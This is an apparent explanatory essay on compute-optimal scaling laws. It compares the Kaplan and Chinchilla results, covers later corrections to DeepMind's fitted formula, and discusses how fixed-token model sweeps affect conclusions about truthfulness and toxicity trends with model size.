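One way to find the best split is to compare training curves. The researchers took models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. They plotted the loss of every run against the compute used so far. The lower edge of this chart, called the envelope, shows the lowest loss any run achieved for each amount of compute. At 1,500 points along the envelope, they noted the size of the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had been trained on, then fitted power laws to those sizes and token counts.

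They also trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, for example, a 1-billion-parameter model can train on 500 billion tokens, but a 10-billion-parameter model can train on only 50 billion. The small model has too few parameters to make full use of its text, while the large one runs out of compute before it has learned enough. A plot of final loss against model size is therefore U-shaped. The researchers fitted a parabola to the curve for each budget and took its lowest point as the best size.

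The third estimate came from fitting one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

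To get the best split from the formula, substitute D = C/6N and find the N that minimises the loss. The minimum is where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens, so there is nothing to gain by trading one for the other. Solving for N and D gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

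*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that parameters and tokens grow at the same rate only if α and β are equal. In that case, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget.

The table below gives the exponents from each method. The tokens per parameter are the token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list for three model sizes, divided by the number of parameters.

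| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Tokens per parameter, 1 billion parameters | 67 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Equal compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 20 | 25 | 27 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 27 | 61 | 94 |

All three methods imply that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as many tokens. This disagrees sharply with the 2020 rule, whose exponents were 0.73 and 0.27. The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the two methods that estimate the optimum directly from the training runs. The third method, a fitted formula, gives much higher ratios for large models, and researchers took two years to explain why.

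At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule becomes C = 120N², so the best model size for a budget C is the square root of C/120. DeepMind put Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, which gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For a model of GPT-3's size, the paper recommends 3.7 trillion tokens in one place and 4.2 trillion in another, both more than twelve times what OpenAI used.

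By the same arithmetic, 300 billion tokens suit a model of about 15 billion parameters. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version, with 23 tokens per parameter, was therefore close to compute-optimal. The smaller versions were overtrained, and the 175-billion-parameter version was badly undertrained. In the Gopher family, the five smaller models were overtrained and Gopher itself was undertrained. Anthropic's 400 billion tokens would suit a model of about 20 billion parameters, a size between those of its two largest models.

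### Chinchilla

The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end, partly because a smaller model would have needed more text, and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla has the same 80 layers as Gopher, but each is half as wide. Since the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, this cuts the parameter count to a quarter. The two models used about the same compute. The 6ND rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, while DeepMind's own more detailed counts for Gopher are 5.76 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³.

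On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, compared with 54.4% for Gopher, and predicted text better on every part of a large test collection called the Pile. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the Pile result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages.

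Size and training tokens were not the only differences between the two models:

- DeepMind switched to a newer optimiser, AdamW (the optimiser is the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates), and kept a higher-precision copy of the weights during training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, this combination clearly lowered the loss.
- Chinchilla's peak learning rate was two and a half times Gopher's, and its batches were half the size.
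- The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, changed slightly. About 94% of its tokens were the same as Gopher's.
- Both models trained on MassiveText, but in different proportions. Books rose from 27% to 30% of the mixture and web pages from MassiveWeb, its largest part, fell from 48% to 45%. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla went through MassiveWeb about 1.2 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

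Some of Chinchilla's lead probably comes from the optimiser. A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of dividing compute differently between parameters and training tokens. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the predicted optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's training-curve method. The researchers trained models very close to those sizes, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens compared with the larger model's 35 billion, ended with the lower loss.

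Gopher's budget is almost 200 times the largest of the nine equal-compute budgets, so Chinchilla also tested a long extrapolation. The extrapolation held up, but DeepMind trained no other models at that scale. The researchers also noticed that the optimal size seemed to grow a little more slowly at high compute than their power law predicted. If so, even Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters may have been too many.

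### The learning-rate schedule and the 2020 estimate

Why had OpenAI's researchers reached such a different answer two years earlier? Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning-rate schedule was part of the reason.

DeepMind lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at a tenth of the peak when the planned run ends. While the rate is high, the model learns quickly, but its large updates keep overshooting the best values for the weights. Smaller updates let the weights settle, and the loss drops further. The longer the planned run, the later this happens.

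Two copies of a model can have the same parameter count, training tokens and compute but end with different losses. If a developer plans to train one copy on 130 billion tokens but stops it at 10 billion, its learning rate is still almost at its peak, so its loss is higher than that of a copy planned for 10 billion tokens from the start. Anyone who treats the higher loss as the result of training on 10 billion tokens will underestimate how well the model can do with that much data.

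DeepMind tested learning-rate schedules that were 1 to 5 times as long as the actual training run. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Similarly, every point on the envelope of training curves came from the last 15% of its run. For the same reason, a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from the middle of a long run will usually have a higher loss than a finished model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

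Kaplan and colleagues had used a single learning-rate schedule of about 130 billion tokens and taken the results for shorter runs from partway through it. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split of compute between model size and data.

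Two studies tested the explanation in 2024, and both found that learning rate decay explained little of the difference between the OpenAI and DeepMind results. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected one thing at a time until they reached DeepMind's. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

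| Set-up | Exponent for N | Range of optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned for each size | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

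The biggest correction is to include the model's last layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, when counting model size and compute. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both. This omission removes 94% of the parameters that do the computing in the smallest model in the experiment, but only 8% in the largest. Small models therefore looked much smaller than they were, which made the optimal size appear to grow more steeply with compute than it does.

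The next correction concerns warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate climbs to its peak. In the 2020 set-up, warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Many of the small models should have stopped training before that but had to continue to finish warmup, so small budgets seemed to require a lot of data. The learning-rate schedule did distort the 2020 estimate, but mostly through warmup.

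Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length changed the exponent by only 0.03. At each budget Porian and colleagues studied, the best model used at most 10 billion tokens, and a 131-billion-token schedule lowers the learning rate by less than 1.5% over the first 10 billion. Nearly every run in the comparison had therefore trained with almost no decay, which may be why adding it lowered all the losses without changing the ranking much.

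The 2020 paper's published exponent of 0.73 doesn't appear in the table because Kaplan and colleagues first found 0.88, then adjusted it for the overly large batches used to train their small models. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size without correcting the counting or warmup, they got 0.72.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used DeepMind's fitted formula to generate artificial training curves for models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range in the 2020 study. They then analysed the curves without counting the embedding weights, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. So even if DeepMind's law were exactly right, someone who studied small models and counted parameters this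 way would have arrived at something close to OpenAI's rule.

They also trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Using several planned run lengths instead of one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind had suggested that this change would lower it.

### Errors in the fitted formula

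The constants in DeepMind's formula turned out to be wrong. The formula gave an optimum of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, which implies about 60 tokens per parameter, three times the ratio from the training curves. To investigate why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, inferring each loss from the colour of its dot, because DeepMind had not released its data.

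They found two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all runs when it should have added them up. This made the values so small that the program stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed. DeepMind's paper also rounded its exponents too heavily. The value for β in the paper's source files was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens.

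The early stop also explains why DeepMind's range for the formula's exponent for N, 0.454 to 0.455, was strangely narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range this narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

Their corrected fit is

$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The two exponents are now nearly equal. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gives an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The correction strengthened DeepMind's main conclusion, because the one result of the three that had differed now matches the other two.

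The corrected formula also gives an idea of what was holding each model back:

| Model | Training tokens | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher family, 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 0.318 | 0.132 | 2.27 |
| Gopher family, 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 0.181 | 0.132 | 2.13 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
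| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Most of the avoidable loss in the two smaller models comes from having too few parameters. In Gopher, most of it comes from too little data, and adding parameters would not have reduced that part. The two shortages contribute almost equally to the avoidable loss in Chinchilla.

The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's, which seems small next to their difference on MMLU. The new optimiser may account for part of Chinchilla's lead. The formula may also underestimate Gopher's loss. Besiroglu and colleagues found that five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had much higher losses than it predicted, and Gopher's ratio of 1.1 is not far above that.

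### How far the ratio depends on data and scale

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well in experiments similar to DeepMind's. After all corrections, Porian and colleagues found optimal ratios of 14 to 16 on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. Extrapolating to Chinchilla's compute, they predicted an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Their replication was independent and used different text, though all its models had fewer than a billion parameters.

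Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper don't match the model dimensions listed beside them, with discrepancies of up to 15%. Refitting with three different sets of counts gave about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by the same factor changes the ratio but leaves it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count is worse, because it affects small models most and makes the ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the embeddings causes this kind of error. Schaeffer and colleagues reused the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, so their result applies to the analysis of those runs and doesn't show whether other models would behave the same way.

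The best balance between parameters and tokens depends somewhat on the training text. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute method on other text, they got exponents of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens on a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens on computer code. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that the optimum shifts towards more data and fewer parameters as the training text becomes harder to compress. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that better text favours larger models, with a parameter exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text. The amount of text in a token also varies, so *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures data in bytes and includes the tokenizer's compression rate as a variable.

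Researchers have also questioned the methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines systematic biases in the equal-compute method, which can arise when the curve of loss against model size is lopsided or the tested sizes are not centred on its lowest point. A deeper problem is that the fitted formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. *Skaling* tested this assumption on 404 runs from the earlier Farseer project and 134 new ones, and found that increasing parameters and tokens together lowered the loss more than the sum of the two separate effects. The additive formula was accurate for balanced models but several percent off for those with far too much or too little data for their size. The study's replacement keeps the same two terms but raises their sum to a power, k, before adding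 the constant E.

When k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. The new fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45, although DeepMind's original runs were much closer to additive.

In the Farseer runs, the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute C grows, roughly as C to the power −0.15, while in the new runs it rises slightly. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the optimal ratios given by the old and new formulas already differ about tenfold.

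More careful fitting can't settle this if the runs are consistent with more than one answer. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for all the versions of DeepMind's formula that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure chose. They extrapolated these to 300 times the largest training budget, keeping to 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, but on artificial data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible score differed by a factor of 75.

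Gopher and GPT-3 still appear undertrained, even under the Farseer trend, which is the most favourable to them. Under that trend, the optimal number of tokens per parameter would roughly halve as compute increased from the largest runs in the project's main grid to Gopher's budget. The *Skaling* study treats 10 to 40 tokens per parameter as the optimal range on those runs, so the optimum at Gopher's scale would be around 5 to 20. Gopher had 1.1 and GPT-3 had 1.7. The case is weaker for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, whose 7.7 tokens per parameter is too few by the rule of 20 but could be about right if the Farseer trend holds.

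## What a fixed-token size trend can be attributed to

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, only the largest model in each of the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic families was undertrained. All the smaller ones were overtrained. The last step in each plot therefore goes to a much bigger model and also crosses from too much text to too little. How much this matters depends on how much of the trend comes from that step:

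| Measure | Change up to the second-largest model tested | Change from there to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, true answers on TruthfulQA | −13.4 points (350 million to 6.7 billion) | −3.2 points (6.7 billion to 175 billion) |
| Gopher, TruthfulQA multiple choice with ten worked examples | +0.9 points (1.4 billion to 7.1 billion) | +20.8 points (7.1 billion to 280 billion) |
| Gopher, alignment questionnaire from BIG-bench | +26.7 points (44 million to 7.1 billion) | +36.3 points (7.1 billion to 280 billion) |

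The largest model's shortage of training text can't explain most of the decline with size that Lin and colleagues measured in GPT-3's TruthfulQA scores. About four fifths of that decline occurred among models trained on at least 45 tokens per parameter, more than twice the compute-optimal figure. On the questions that Lin and colleagues had not tried out beforehand, the largest model scored slightly higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Parameter count and compute remain possible explanations, as does tokens per parameter, which fell from 843 to 45 across the smaller models.

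Gopher's results depend much more on the last step in model size. Nearly all of its improvement on TruthfulQA with ten examples comes between a model trained on 42 tokens per parameter and the 280-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 1.1. If too little training text hurts this score as it hurts loss, the larger model would have scored even higher with enough text. DeepMind couldn't test this because these models were all trained on 300 billion tokens.

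Some of the 2021 trends level off as models get larger. Toxicity in the Gopher family stopped rising at around 7.1 billion parameters, and people's preference for Anthropic's larger models stopped growing between 13 and 52 billion. Perhaps size stopped making a difference at that scale, or perhaps the trends would have continued if the largest models had been trained on more text.

### Loss with and without more text

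Loss is the one measure for which researchers have a formula in both parameters and tokens, so it can be used to show what a fixed-token sweep leaves out. A developer going from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, as DeepMind did with Gopher, could train both models on 300 billion tokens or increase the number of tokens along with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 5.9 trillion tokens for 280 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for 10 billion parameters. At the latter ratio, a 7.1-billion-parameter model needs about 146 billion tokens.

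DeepMind's formula gives loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With the published constants, the parameter term is 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger, a fall of 0.13. If both models train on 300 billion tokens, the data term is 0.25 for both, so the whole improvement in loss comes from the parameter term. If the larger model trains on proportionally more text than the smaller one, the data term also falls, from 0.31 to 0.11, and the total improvement is 0.33.

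The published constants contain the errors that Besiroglu and colleagues found, so the table repeats the calculation with DeepMind's unrounded constants and with the 2024 refit:

| Constants | Fall in loss from more parameters | Fall in loss from more text | Total | Share visible at fixed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as published | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 40% |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 43% |
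| 2024 refit | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 51% |

The effect of parameters is the same in all three rows. The fits disagree about the effect of text, which a fixed-token sweep can't measure. The figures for text are also less certain than they look. No run used for these fits had more than about 500 billion training tokens, so 5.9 trillion tokens is a twelvefold extrapolation, and the refit's value for B, 2,085, has a standard error of 1,293. The error in B partly offsets the error in β, so the fall in loss is better known than B. But as Mlodozeniec and Frei showed, equally good fits can diverge widely when extrapolated.

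If both models train on 300 billion tokens, the larger takes 39 times as much compute as the smaller. If the tokens grow in proportion to the parameters, it takes about 1,600 times as much. A fairer comparison fixes the compute at 39 times what the 7.1-billion-parameter model uses on 300 billion tokens. Under the refitted formula, the best split of that compute is about 67 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, which would lower the loss by 0.15. Putting all the extra compute into parameters lowers it by 0.13, so by this estimate the Gopher approach lost surprisingly little. With the published constants, the best split lowers the loss by 0.19. The smaller model already had plenty of text, so adding parameters was a good use of compute at first and became a poor one only as the model grew larger.

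The formula also suggests that Anthropic's preference scores may have plateaued because the last step in the sweep was a smaller improvement than the increase in model size implies. Going from 13 to 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens should lower the loss by about 0.06, compared with about 0.11 if both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. These figures are rough because DeepMind fitted the formula's constants to its own text.

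### Two families trained on the same collection

Real models show a similar gap. In 2023 Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, released seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter from the Pile, a public text collection. The Pythia models learned from the same collection but had 300 billion tokens at every size. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, measured both families' loss on the same test text and their accuracy on seven common-sense tasks:

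| Model | Training tokens | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 1.720 | 51.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 300 billion | 1.582 | 56.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT, 2.7 billion | 53 billion | 1.834 | 46.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | 257 billion | 1.572 | 57.0% |

The two larger models are similar in size, amount of training text and score. The two smaller models are also similar in size, but the Cerebras model was trained on less than a fifth as much text as the Pythia model and scored much lower. As a result, accuracy rises by 10.8 points from the smaller to the larger Cerebras model, but by only 4.9 points in Pythia. Plotting accuracy against parameter count would make size appear to matter more than twice as much in the Cerebras family.

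Even the shape of the trend depends on how many tokens the developer gave each model size. Dey and colleagues found that accuracy departed from a straight line as models grew in both Pythia and OPT, a Meta family that also had 300 billion tokens at every size. In the Cerebras family, accuracy stayed on the line. They also confirmed that about 20 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal on the Pile, and that loss at a given compute gets steadily worse as the ratio rises above that. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, at 25 tokens per parameter, is only 0.3% above the best loss for its compute, and the smaller Pythia models are further above it. The trend across the Pythia family therefore partly reflects the larger models being closer to the compute-optimal ratio.

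The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the families differ in learning rates, batch sizes and some details of the network. Dey and colleagues ran one test of bias but didn't test for factual accuracy or toxicity.

Training every model on 20 tokens per parameter wouldn't have solved the attribution problem either, because parameters and text would grow together and a slope could come from either of them. The two families are more informative together than separately. The smaller Pythia model is about the same size as the smaller Cerebras model but was trained on more text, and its accuracy is 5.1 points higher. The larger Pythia model has more parameters than the smaller one but was trained on the same amount of text, and its accuracy is another 4.9 points higher.

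### Why alignment metrics are harder than loss

Call the score on some test M, and treat it as a function of parameters N and tokens D. The slope that a researcher sees against the logarithm of parameter count depends on how the developer chose the token counts:

$$\text{fixed tokens: } \frac{\partial M}{\partial \log N} \qquad\qquad \text{tokens in proportion: } \frac{\partial M}{\partial \log N} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial \log D}$$

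DeepMind's loss formula adds a parameter term to a data term, so extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text the models are trained on. A researcher with only a fixed-token sweep can therefore recover the parameter term and apply it to models trained on more text. The *Skaling* experiments suggest that the two terms don't simply add up, so this works only approximately.

Even if the formula is exactly right, E and the data term look like a single constant, about 1.95 in the refit, when every model is trained on 300 billion tokens. The researcher would mistake this for the lowest loss any model could reach, but training on more text could lower it by up to about 0.13.

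No one had shown in 2021 that truthfulness or toxicity follows an additive formula like this. Even a score that depends only on loss may not follow one. On a hypothetical test, models might guess at random until their loss drops to 1.95, then gain five percentage points for every further 0.01. Going from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.13 whether the models are trained on 300 billion or 5.9 trillion tokens. On 300 billion tokens, the loss falls from 2.13 to 2.00, so both models are still guessing and size seems to have no effect. On 5.9 trillion, it falls from 2.04 to 1.91, and the larger model scores 19 points higher. A threshold like this could explain why Gopher's score on TruthfulQA with ten examples stays flat and then jumps, although three models are too few to tell.

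A score may also depend on parameters and training text in ways that loss doesn't capture. A model can repeat a superstition only if the claim appeared often enough in its training text and the model retained it. Rejecting the superstition may also require a correction in that text, which could be much rarer. *Pythia* reports a joint effect of parameters and text on ordinary factual tasks. Accuracy was linked to how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 45% of training.

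Parameters and training tokens could have opposite effects. Suppose the share of false answers rises by three percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and falls by four for every tenfold increase in tokens. A fixed-token sweep would then correctly show false answers rising by three points for each tenfold increase in model size. A family trained on 20 tokens per parameter would, also correctly, show them falling by one point, because tokens would increase tenfold along with parameters. The trend in loss can't reverse like this, because more parameters and more tokens both lower loss. Extrapolating from a fixed-token sweep could therefore give the wrong amount of improvement in loss, but not the wrong direction.

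Lin and colleagues thought that larger models repeat more falsehoods because they learn the training text better. If so, a small model should also become less truthful when it trains for longer, at least until it stops learning. Their experiments couldn't test this because they varied only model size within each family. Whatever the result, such a test would have given better evidence about their explanation than testing another model size.

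### Three questions about scale

People who asked in 2021 whether scale makes models more or less aligned could have meant at least three things:

- What happens to the score if a model has more parameters but trains on the same text?
- What happens if a developer has more compute and spends it well?
- What will the next generation of models be like?

A fixed-token sweep shows the effect of adding parameters, at least for the amount of text used. Much of what researchers wrote in 2021 holds up when read as a claim about that effect. For example, Rae and colleagues said that more parameters made DeepMind's models match the tone of a toxic prompt more closely, and this was true of the models trained on 300 billion tokens.

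Measuring the effect of well-allocated compute requires models close to the best split between parameters and training tokens at each compute budget. In the loss example, loss falls by 0.15 across such models, only slightly more than the 0.13 at a fixed token count. The difference could be much larger for an alignment metric that responds strongly to the amount of training text, and a fixed-token sweep doesn't show how large.

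Forecasting the next generation of models also requires a guess about how developers will train them. In 2021 a fixed-token trend was a reasonable basis for a forecast, because developers were making models bigger without training them on more text. If both that practice and the trends themselves had continued, the 2021 slopes would have described the next models fairly well.

Lin and colleagues thought that a GPT-3 five times as large would probably not do dramatically better on TruthfulQA. How safe that forecast was depends on how much text the larger model would train on. By the refitted formula, its loss would be only about 0.025 lower than GPT-3's if it trained on the same 300 billion tokens, but about 0.08 lower if it trained on five times as many. With the same amount of text, the forecast was fairly safe because the larger model would hardly have been better at predicting text. It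 was much riskier for OpenAI's next model, which might train on more text.

Developers also did not settle on 20 tokens per parameter after DeepMind's paper. Dey and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LaMA model trained on about four times as many tokens as their own model of that size, or close to 80 per parameter. Training a smaller model on more tokens can save compute overall because the model takes less compute to use. They calculated that most of their Cerebras models reach a lower loss than Pythia for the same combined compute of training and use, but only until each model has processed about 200 billion tokens for its users. A trend measured at the compute-optimal split can therefore also be a poor guide to the models people use.

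### The case for keeping the text fixed

There are good arguments for fixed-token sweeps, and the Pythia suite deliberately used this design a year after DeepMind's result. *Pythia* explains that its developers preferred consistency, and control over as many sources of variation as possible, to getting the best performance from each model. They chose 300 billion tokens to match GPT-3 and OPT. They also used the same batch size for every model, about 2.1 million tokens, so that all the models went through the same number of updates, unlike the GPT-3 models. They still varied the peak learning rate, which was about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

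The main advantage of a fixed-token design is that every model is trained on the same text. In the Cerebras family, by contrast, the smallest model was trained on 2.2 billion tokens and the largest on 257 billion. If the largest repeated more conspiracy theories, the reason might be that its training text was over a hundred times longer and contained more of them. Using the same text for every model rules out that explanation, which is valuable in a study of falsehoods that people write online.

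A fixed token count also doesn't depend on an estimate of the best way to split compute between parameters and tokens. A developer who had followed OpenAI's 2020 rule at every size would have built a family that looked badly unbalanced two years later. Under the formula DeepMind first published, the best ratio for large models was several times higher than 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues found the figure of 20 robust to errors in the parameter counts, but it can still change with the text and the tokenizer. Researchers can keep using a family trained on 300 billion tokens at every size even if these estimates change.

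Defenders of the design can also object to calling compute a confounder. A confounder is usually an outside factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, as when hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings. Here, the extra compute is part of training a larger model. A developer who adds parameters to a model of this kind and keeps the text the same has to use more compute, because every token passes through more weights. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the size or the compute caused a change in truthfulness.

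If the question is only about adding parameters while the amount of training text stays fixed, there is no need to choose between size and compute as the explanation. The difference matters when someone applies the result to a model trained on a different amount of text, because training longer also increases compute.

A fixed-token design controls well for differences in text, but it measures the size trend at only one token count. A 2021 sweep could show that larger models were less truthful after 300 billion tokens, but not whether they would still be less truthful after 3 trillion.

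### What alignment writers made of the 2022 result

Writers on AI alignment noticed DeepMind's finding quickly, but they mostly discussed what it meant for the speed and cost of AI progress. The Alignment Newsletter (2022), in which the researcher Rohin Shah summarised new papers, covered Gopher and Chinchilla in the same July issue. Shah found the shared token count the most interesting aspect of the Gopher paper because it let researchers see the effect of adding parameters "(and thus training compute)" without changing the amount of text. Shah also mentioned the surprising rise on TruthfulQA and that a polite prompt removed the upward trend in toxicity.

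In the next summary, Shah explained that models like Gopher had the wrong balance of parameters and text, but called them "significantly overtrained", whereas DeepMind says they were undertrained. Shah's comments on the result are about forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Better use of the same compute suggested earlier dates, but some forecasts start from the number of parameters that transformative AI would need, and these could move later because each parameter now required more training. The Alignment Newsletter doesn't revisit the Gopher trends in truthfulness and toxicity to discuss whether more text would change them.

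According to Besiroglu and colleagues, *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular post by the blogger nostalgebraist, used DeepMind's fitted constants to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of training data. These were the faulty constants, which put Gopher's loss from limited data at about 0.25, nearly twice the 0.13 in the refit. They therefore probably overstated how much a data shortage would raise loss. This argument was again about loss, not alignment metrics.

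Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created TruthfulQA, came closest to making the point about truthfulness, before DeepMind published its result. In a February 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, they compared newer models on their test. They thought InstructGPT would probably improve faster than a straight-line extrapolation of its scores, "assuming that both model size and training/finetuning data are scaled up". That condition separates data from size, but they didn't apply it to the original GPT-3 trend.

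Larger versions of WebGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to search the web, more often gave answers that were both true and informative. But Evans and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had also let the larger versions write more candidate answers and pick the best one. As a result, the 175-billion-parameter version used about 3,700 times as much compute to answer a question as the 760-million-parameter version, whereas the difference in size alone would account for a factor of about 230. Evans and colleagues considered the overall trends on their test still uncertain.

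The Chinchilla paper draws this distinction for one alignment metric, toxicity. The Gopher study had found that lowering loss by adding parameters barely changed how much toxic text the models wrote without a prompt. Hoffmann and colleagues used a pair of models to test whether this was also true when the lower loss came from a better balance of parameters and training text.

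## Gopher and Chinchilla: truthfulness, bias and toxicity at equal compute

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens, using about the same compute. It also has lower loss, with a perplexity of 7.16 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 7.75 for Gopher.

In the 2021 sweeps, models with more parameters also had more compute and usually a lower loss. Chinchilla has fewer parameters than Gopher but the same compute and a lower loss, so explanations that fitted the 2021 plots equally well predict different results for these two models.

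### What each explanation predicts

The 2021 truthfulness trends went in both directions. Larger GPT-3 models gave fewer true answers on TruthfulQA, while larger Gopher models did better on a multiple-choice version. The table shows how Chinchilla should compare with Gopher if one quantity alone had produced each trend:

| Quantity | Gopher to Chinchilla | If it made larger GPT-3 models less truthful | If it made larger Gopher models more truthful |
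|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Down fourfold | Chinchilla more truthful | Chinchilla less truthful |
| Training compute | About level | No change | No change |
| Loss | Lower | Chinchilla less truthful | Chinchilla more truthful |
| Tokens per parameter | Up from 1.1 to 20 | Chinchilla more truthful | Chinchilla less truthful |
| Training tokens | Up more than fourfold | No prediction | No prediction |

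The last row is blank because the number of training tokens didn't vary in either sweep, so it can't have caused the trends. It could still affect the score, and a large effect could hide the effects of the other quantities.

### TruthfulQA

Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on the multiple-choice version:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Gopher family, 7.1 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
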